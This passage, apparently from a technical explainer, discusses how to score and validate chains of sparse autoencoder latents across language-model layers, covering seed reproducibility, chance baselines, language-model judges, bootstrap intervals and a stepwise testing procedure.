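Another approach is to train SAEs that agree more closely across seeds. Stronger penalties can help, as the ReLU results show, but they usually make reconstruction somewhat worse. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to directions in which the model's activity varies little, which made latents more reproducible but explained substantially less of the variance. Archetypal SAEs, which tie each latent to examples from the data, had looked stable in image models, but the team couldn't get competitive reconstructions from them on text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* cites later work that attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and to how researchers measured stability.

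Pooling several SAEs was more successful. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from SAEs with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less reproducible during training, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

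Two runs with the same seed, data and settings would give identical latents even if they described the model poorly, so agreement between independent seeds is better evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had descriptions that predicted when they fired.

### Neurons as units

Neurons avoid the problem because they are part of the model and don't change when someone trains another SAE. Two publications in late 2026 strengthened the case for using them. Cammarata's October essay estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that one neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same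 time. Cammarata's colleague Balsam regards MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention.

A chain of neurons would not depend on the seed, size or training data of any dictionary. Researchers could also calculate a coupling matrix for neurons directly from the model's weights. Using neurons would also avoid losing the activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

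The links would still have to be found, and several neurons can detect the same feature even if each has one main job. If twelve neurons detect praise at one layer and five at the next, the chain has to link groups. A chain of neurons would also have gaps where the residual stream carries a feature forward. For example, an MLP neuron at layer 14 can write a praise vector that stays in the stream until layer 17 without any neuron at layers 15 or 16 firing for praise. The chain would show where the model computes something, but not how long the result stays in the stream.

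Neurons don't help much with chains between models either, because they depend on the model's own seed. Wang and colleagues found that SAE latents matched much better than neurons between Pythia and Mamba.

### Seeds as a yardstick for layers

Agreement between seeds at one layer gives a baseline for judging agreement between layers. Suppose 45% of the latents at layer 14 have a match at layer 15, but two SAEs trained on layer 15 with different seeds match each other on only 60% of their latents. Much of the 55% without a match would then have lacked one even if the model's features had not changed between the layers, so not all of those latents can be counted as features that ended.

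A latent at layer 14 finds a match only if its feature persists and the SAE at layer 15 learns it. If the second condition is equally likely for all features, then

$$\text{share that persists} \approx \frac{\text{match rate between layers}}{\text{match rate between seeds at the later layer}} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

The same kind of correction applies to lineages across checkpoints. Both rates must use the same matching rule, threshold, text, dictionary size and sparsity, and the SAEs for the two layers must also have different seeds. Otherwise a shared seed could raise the match rate between layers but not the rate between seeds within a layer, and features would seem more persistent than they are.

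Some latents are almost certain to reappear and others almost certain not to, so looking at individual latents is more informative than taking a single average. If a praise latent appears in nearly every SAE at layer 14 but has no match in any of ten SAEs at layer 15, the model has probably changed how it represents praise. If the latent appears in only one SAE at layer 14, we would expect no match at layer 15 even if the model had changed nothing.

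## How should a chain be scored and checked?

The links of the praise chain in GPT-2 Large have top-1 masses of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. To tell whether these scores are good, we need to know how to combine them, what unrelated latents would score, and how many other chains the researchers could have shown instead.

### Scoring a link

The basic score of a link is the similarity between its two latents that the matching rule used, such as a cosine, a correlation or a top-1 mass. Another candidate may score almost as high.

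The margin measures this. Cao and colleagues define it for their Wasserstein distance $D$ as the gap between the nearest counterpart $j^*$ and the runner-up:

$$\Delta_i = \min_{j \ne j^*} D(i,j) - D(i,j^*)$$

They prove that if no estimated distance is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the nearest counterpart stays the nearest whenever the margin $\Delta_i > 2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the error adds $\varepsilon$ to the distance of the true nearest latent and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from that of the next nearest. The same argument works for similarities. If the two best candidates have correlations of 0.82 and 0.78, and either value could be off by 0.03, the margin of 0.04 is less than the required 0.06 and is too small to tell which is better.

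A link with a small margin can still be correct. The speech latent that Kaneko and colleagues followed has a margin of only 0.04 because it splits into two successors with masses of 0.22 and 0.18. Two near-duplicates in the next dictionary would also leave a small margin, although either would be an acceptable match. In such cases it makes more sense to link the latent to a group than to drop the link.

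Another check is whether each latent is the other's best match. Requiring this removes links in which a latent's closest counterpart is much closer to something else, but it also removes real merges. For example, two attribution latents in GPT-2 Large share a strongest counterpart, and at most one of them can be that counterpart's own best match. Applied strictly, the test would leave most of the dictionary without links, because at a top-1 mass of 0.28 no more than 22% of latents can have different strongest counterparts. The test also depends only on rank, so two leftover latents can be each other's best match without being similar.

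### Scoring a chain

A chain of $n$ links can be scored by its lowest link score or by the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the link scores. If three links score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the lowest score is 0.3, but the geometric mean is 0.62, about the same as if all three links had scored 0.62. The lowest score is more relevant to a claim that one feature persists through the whole chain, because a single wrong link makes that claim false.

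Neither summary can detect gradual drift, so a chain also needs a direct comparison of its two ends.

| Score | What it rewards | What it can hide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a link | Close counterparts | Equally close rivals | Published |
| Margin | A clear winner | A winner that is itself a poor match | Published for Wasserstein distance; a proposal for other scores |
| Mutual best match | Exclusive pairs | Poor pairs that choose each other | Proposal for chains |
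| Weakest link | No bad hop | How good the other hops are | Published as a cutoff; a proposal as a score |
| Geometric mean | Good hops overall | One bad hop | Proposal |
| Similarity of the ends | A feature that stays the same | Wrong turns in between, and real change | Published for descriptions; a proposal for directions and activations |

Stecher and colleagues use a weakest-link rule for lineages, in which every link must meet a correlation cutoff. Balagansky and colleagues compare the ends of a chain by having a judge compare descriptions of features several layers apart.

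The weakest link tends to be weaker in a longer chain simply because there are more links, so it is fairer to compare chains of the same length.

### The praise chain as an example

The table compares the praise chain with the averages that Kaneko and colleagues report for 20 chains. For the averages, the last three columns use the mean mass at each hop.

| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Weakest | Geometric mean | Product |
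|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise chain | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| Sparse-to-sparse average | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| End-to-end SAE average | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

If shares of coupling could simply be multiplied, their product, about 2.4%, would be the share of the first latent's coupling that follows this exact route. The rest would take other routes, some of which may rejoin the chain at its last latent. The product shrinks with every hop, so it can't be used to compare chains of different lengths.

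By all three measures, the praise chain is only slightly better than the average chain from the same dictionaries. The masses don't show how similar its two ends are.

### What would chance give?

If a latent's coupling were spread evenly over the 20,480 latents of the next layer, each would get a share of about 0.00005. The praise chain's first link is more than 6,000 times stronger, but this baseline is far too low. Top-1 mass is the largest of the 20,480 shares, and the largest share is above average even when no latent in the next layer corresponds to the original one. If the couplings were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest share would be about 0.00026, five times the even share.

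Coupling in real dictionaries is also much more concentrated than that. Kaneko and colleagues measure the concentration with an effective rank, the number of equally strong counterparts that would give the same entropy as the actual shares. In GPT-2 Large, it averages 45 for ordinary SAEs and 13 for sparse-to-sparse learning. A latent with 45 equal counterparts would have a top-1 mass of 0.022, so a mass of 0.31 is about 14 times as high, rather than 6,000 times.

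Random pairs of real latents are a better baseline, but the two latents in most pairs never fire together, so almost any matching rule will beat them. The baseline also has to include the search, because each link is the best of thousands of candidates. For scores based on activations, one can pair each document's activations at one layer with a different document's activations at the next, then search for the best matches again. This keeps every latent's firing rate and the number of candidates but removes any real correspondence.

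Firing rates matter because frequent latents fire together more often by accident. For two unrelated latents of constant strength, the co-activation is 0.1 if each fires on 10% of tokens, but 0.001 if each fires on 0.1%. A fair control for a frequent latent therefore fires equally often, and preferably about as strongly. Kaneko and colleagues' ablation test used controls matched for strength. Removing them changed the hidden state by a fraction of 0.146, compared with 0.143 for the most active latents. A harder control would also match the topic, for example by comparing the praise latent's successor with a latent for enthusiasm.

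The unchanged residual stream is a baseline for persistence, and it predicts about a third of the variance in the next layer's scores. To test one link against this baseline, we can feed the residual stream vector from layer 14 into the encoder for layer 15 and check whether the successor feature fires on the same tokens as it normally does. If it does, the link supports the claim that the feature persists, but not that layer 14 changed it.

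The scoring method also needs testing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes two altered copies of an SAE for this. One copy reorders the latents and rescales their weights without changing what any latent contributes, so a sound method must recover the order and pass every pair. The other keeps the decoder directions but moves the encoder rows and biases to different latents. Every pair still has a decoder cosine of 1, so a score based on decoders alone would have accepted them all, but the latents fire on the wrong inputs, and no pair passed the study's test of effects on the output.

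### Language models as judges

Most claims about what a link means rely on a language model's comparison of two descriptions. Balagansky and colleagues used about 1,600 such judgements per experiment, covering 100 chains through 16 layers. They began with GPT-4o but switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini because the results were similar. This agreement doesn't show that the models are right, since both read the same descriptions.

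The 1,600 judgements are also not independent. When the judge compares each latent with the start of its chain, one wrong link can lower every later grade, so the uncertainty is closer to that of a sample of 100.

Kaneko and colleagues sampled 50 latents from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large for each method and paired each latent with its strongest counterpart in the next layer. A language model described each latent based on ten held-out texts on which the latent fired. A second language model then judged whether the two descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept, without being shown which method had produced the pair.

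| Pairs | Judged the same concept |
|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse | 72% |
| End-to-end SAE | 48% |
| Random sparse-to-sparse pairs | 2% |

The 2% shows that the judge doesn't accept everything. The gap between the two methods, 36 pairs against 24, is less certain, with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 43 percentage points. The figures also describe single hops. If each hop independently kept the concept 72% of the time, only 37% of three-hop chains would keep it throughout.

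Judges can also be inconsistent. Cao and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times because the ratings fluctuated, and reported 90% intervals of about ±2 percentage points. These intervals reflect variation between repeats on the same 100 pairs. Drawing another 100 pairs could move a rate of 68% up or down by about eight points. Comparisons between the methods are more reliable than the individual rates because all the methods were tested on the same latents.

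The descriptions cause more serious problems. Two vague descriptions, such as "technical terms" and "scientific language", can match even when the latents have little in common. Balagansky and colleagues' instructions to the judge include an example in which words about data labelling and various identifiers in structured text count as the same. A link between two such latents may show only that both respond to something technical.

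Descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations can also make different latents look alike. A latent might fire most strongly on "excellent performance" but usually fire weakly on adjectives in general. Its description would mention praise, and so would that of a true praise latent. Sampling text from the whole range of activations would help, as would including similar text on which the latent does not fire. A stricter test would be to give the judge one latent's description and ask it to predict where the other latent fires.

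Finally, a judge given only descriptions can't test what a latent does. Cao and colleagues also chose links by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much one latent affects another. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the judge rated only 8.6% of these links as similar, compared with 66% to 68% of the links chosen by the best similarity methods. Some of the attribution links may be wrong, but a latent needn't resemble the latents it affects. For example, a latent for Texas can help activate one for Austin, and a judge should rate those two as different.

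Similarity judgements can also change while reconstruction stays almost the same. When Cao and colleagues linked layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2 directly by decoder cosine, the judge found 20.0% of the pairs similar. Composing the links through the layers in between lowered this to 7.8%, but the variance explained after replacing the latents was 91.26% with one method and 91.27% with the other. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a chain has kept its meaning.

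### How certain is a score?

Any score that depends on activations would be somewhat different on other text. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this variation. It draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the score on each. For chains, it should draw whole documents rather than individual tokens. If a praise latent fires 300 times in a sample, but only in three long reviews, there are three independent sources of evidence, and resampling tokens would make the score look far too certain.

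Suvorikova and colleagues developed a joint version of this for comparing several SAEs. They average the activations within each document, so every document counts equally, and use the same resampled documents for every pair of SAEs. The shared resampling matters for a chain because its links share latents and text, so an unusual document can raise or lower several scores at once.

The same resamples can give intervals that hold for all the links together. For each resample, one divides each score's deviation from its original value by that score's standard error and keeps the largest result. If $q$ is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, the interval for link $t$ is

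$$s_t \pm q \cdot \text{standard error}(s_t)$$

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that intervals of this kind become accurate as the number of documents grows, but their proof covers smooth quantities, such as their transport fractions. The choice of a best match is not smooth, because a tiny change in a score can change which match is chosen. It is therefore worth repeating the search on every resample and reporting how often the same chain appears.

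Rare documents are a problem for any bootstrap. In a simulation, Suvorikova and colleagues included an influential type of document that made up 0.5% of the population. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained none of that type, and the 95% intervals from all 145 missed the true value. The intervals contained the true value 27.5% of the time with 64 documents and 92.5% of the time with 1,024. A sample needs about 600 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that type, and many more to give a good estimate.

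Resampling documents doesn't measure the uncertainty from training the SAEs, which can be larger. In a comparison of two topics in a small model, the standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. Top-1 masses are computed from the weights, so they have no document error. The praise chain's 0.31 is uncertain because another set of dictionaries might not contain the same link. Kaneko and colleagues average their main results over five seeds, but latent 18,342 belongs to one dictionary trained with one seed.

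### Choosing the best of many chains

If 1,000 chains all have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured score will typically be about 0.66. On new text, that chain would score about 0.50.

The simplest remedy is to choose chains on some documents and score them on others. Suvorikova and colleagues did this with latents, using half the documents to pick the ten that contributed most to a difference between topics and the rest to measure them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses separate images to train the SAEs, fit predictions and score them, and another 500 to repeat the scoring. It also fixes its main criteria before the measurements and marks every analysis added later.

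Testing many chains also calls for a stricter threshold. If an unrelated chain has a one in 1,000 chance of passing and we start a chain from each of 20,480 latents, about 20 will pass by accident. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers the rate from 5% to about 0.00024%. That may be too strict for a search in which some false chains are acceptable.

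*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It uses knockoffs, decoy variables that imitate the correlations of the real features but carry no extra information about the outcome. If decoys often score as well as real features, the threshold is too low. The method is designed to find features relevant to a task, and applying it to links would require decoys for whole latents. The paper argues that neither scores for descriptions nor interventions solve the problem of testing thousands of features.

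Chains that researchers picked because they are easy to explain are poor evidence about typical chains. Researchers are unlikely to publish a flow graph whose descriptions make no sense, so published examples would look coherent even if most chains were not. Balagansky and colleagues avoid this problem in their appendix by showing the chains that start from the first four latents of a dictionary. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this is close to a random choice, but four chains is a very small sample. If 14 of 20 randomly chosen chains pass a test, the share of all chains that would pass could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If 140 of 200 pass, the range narrows to 63% to 76%.

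The sample of latents should also suit the claim. Sampling latents uniformly gives mostly rare ones, while sampling them in proportion to how often they fire gives mostly broad ones. Reporting results separately for rare and frequent latents avoids choosing between the two methods.

### A procedure for testing one chain

The following order puts the cheap tests before the expensive ones. It is a proposal that combines the published checks.

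1. Write down the claim, the scores and the cutoffs before looking at results. "The same feature persists from layer 14 to layer 17" and "the latent at layer 14 helps to activate the one at layer 17" need different evidence.
2. Divide the text by document into a set for finding the chain and a set for testing it. Count how many test documents activate each latent. If only a handful do, collect more text before going on.
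3. Build the chain on the first set and record each link's similarity, margin and, for couplings, sign. Drop the chain if it is supposed to pass on activation but a link has a negative coupling. If a margin is smaller than twice the likely error, replace the single latent with a group or stop the chain there.
4. Score the chain on the held-out documents, with intervals from resampling whole documents. Drop it if the weakest link's interval extends below the cutoff, or if a different chain wins in a large share of the resamples.
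5. Repeat the search on mismatched documents and compare the links with controls of similar firing rate. Drop the chain if these controls often score as well. For a claim that a layer changed the feature, also drop it if the unchanged residual stream gives the same result.
6. Compare the two ends directly. If they are no more alike than the controls, give up the claim that one feature persists, but keep the chain as a possible record of gradual change.
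7. Have a judge compare descriptions without knowing which pairs are controls, and read some of the underlying text. If the judge accepts the controls about as often as the links, discard the judgements, not the chain.
8. Rebuild the chain with dictionaries from other seeds. If it rarely reappears, treat it as a property of one set of SAEs.
9. For a causal claim, remove each latent in turn and measure the next one's score, then follow the effect along the whole chain while holding other routes fixed. Drop the causal claim if removing an equally active, unrelated latent has as large an effect, or if the effect doesn't reach the last latent through the chain.
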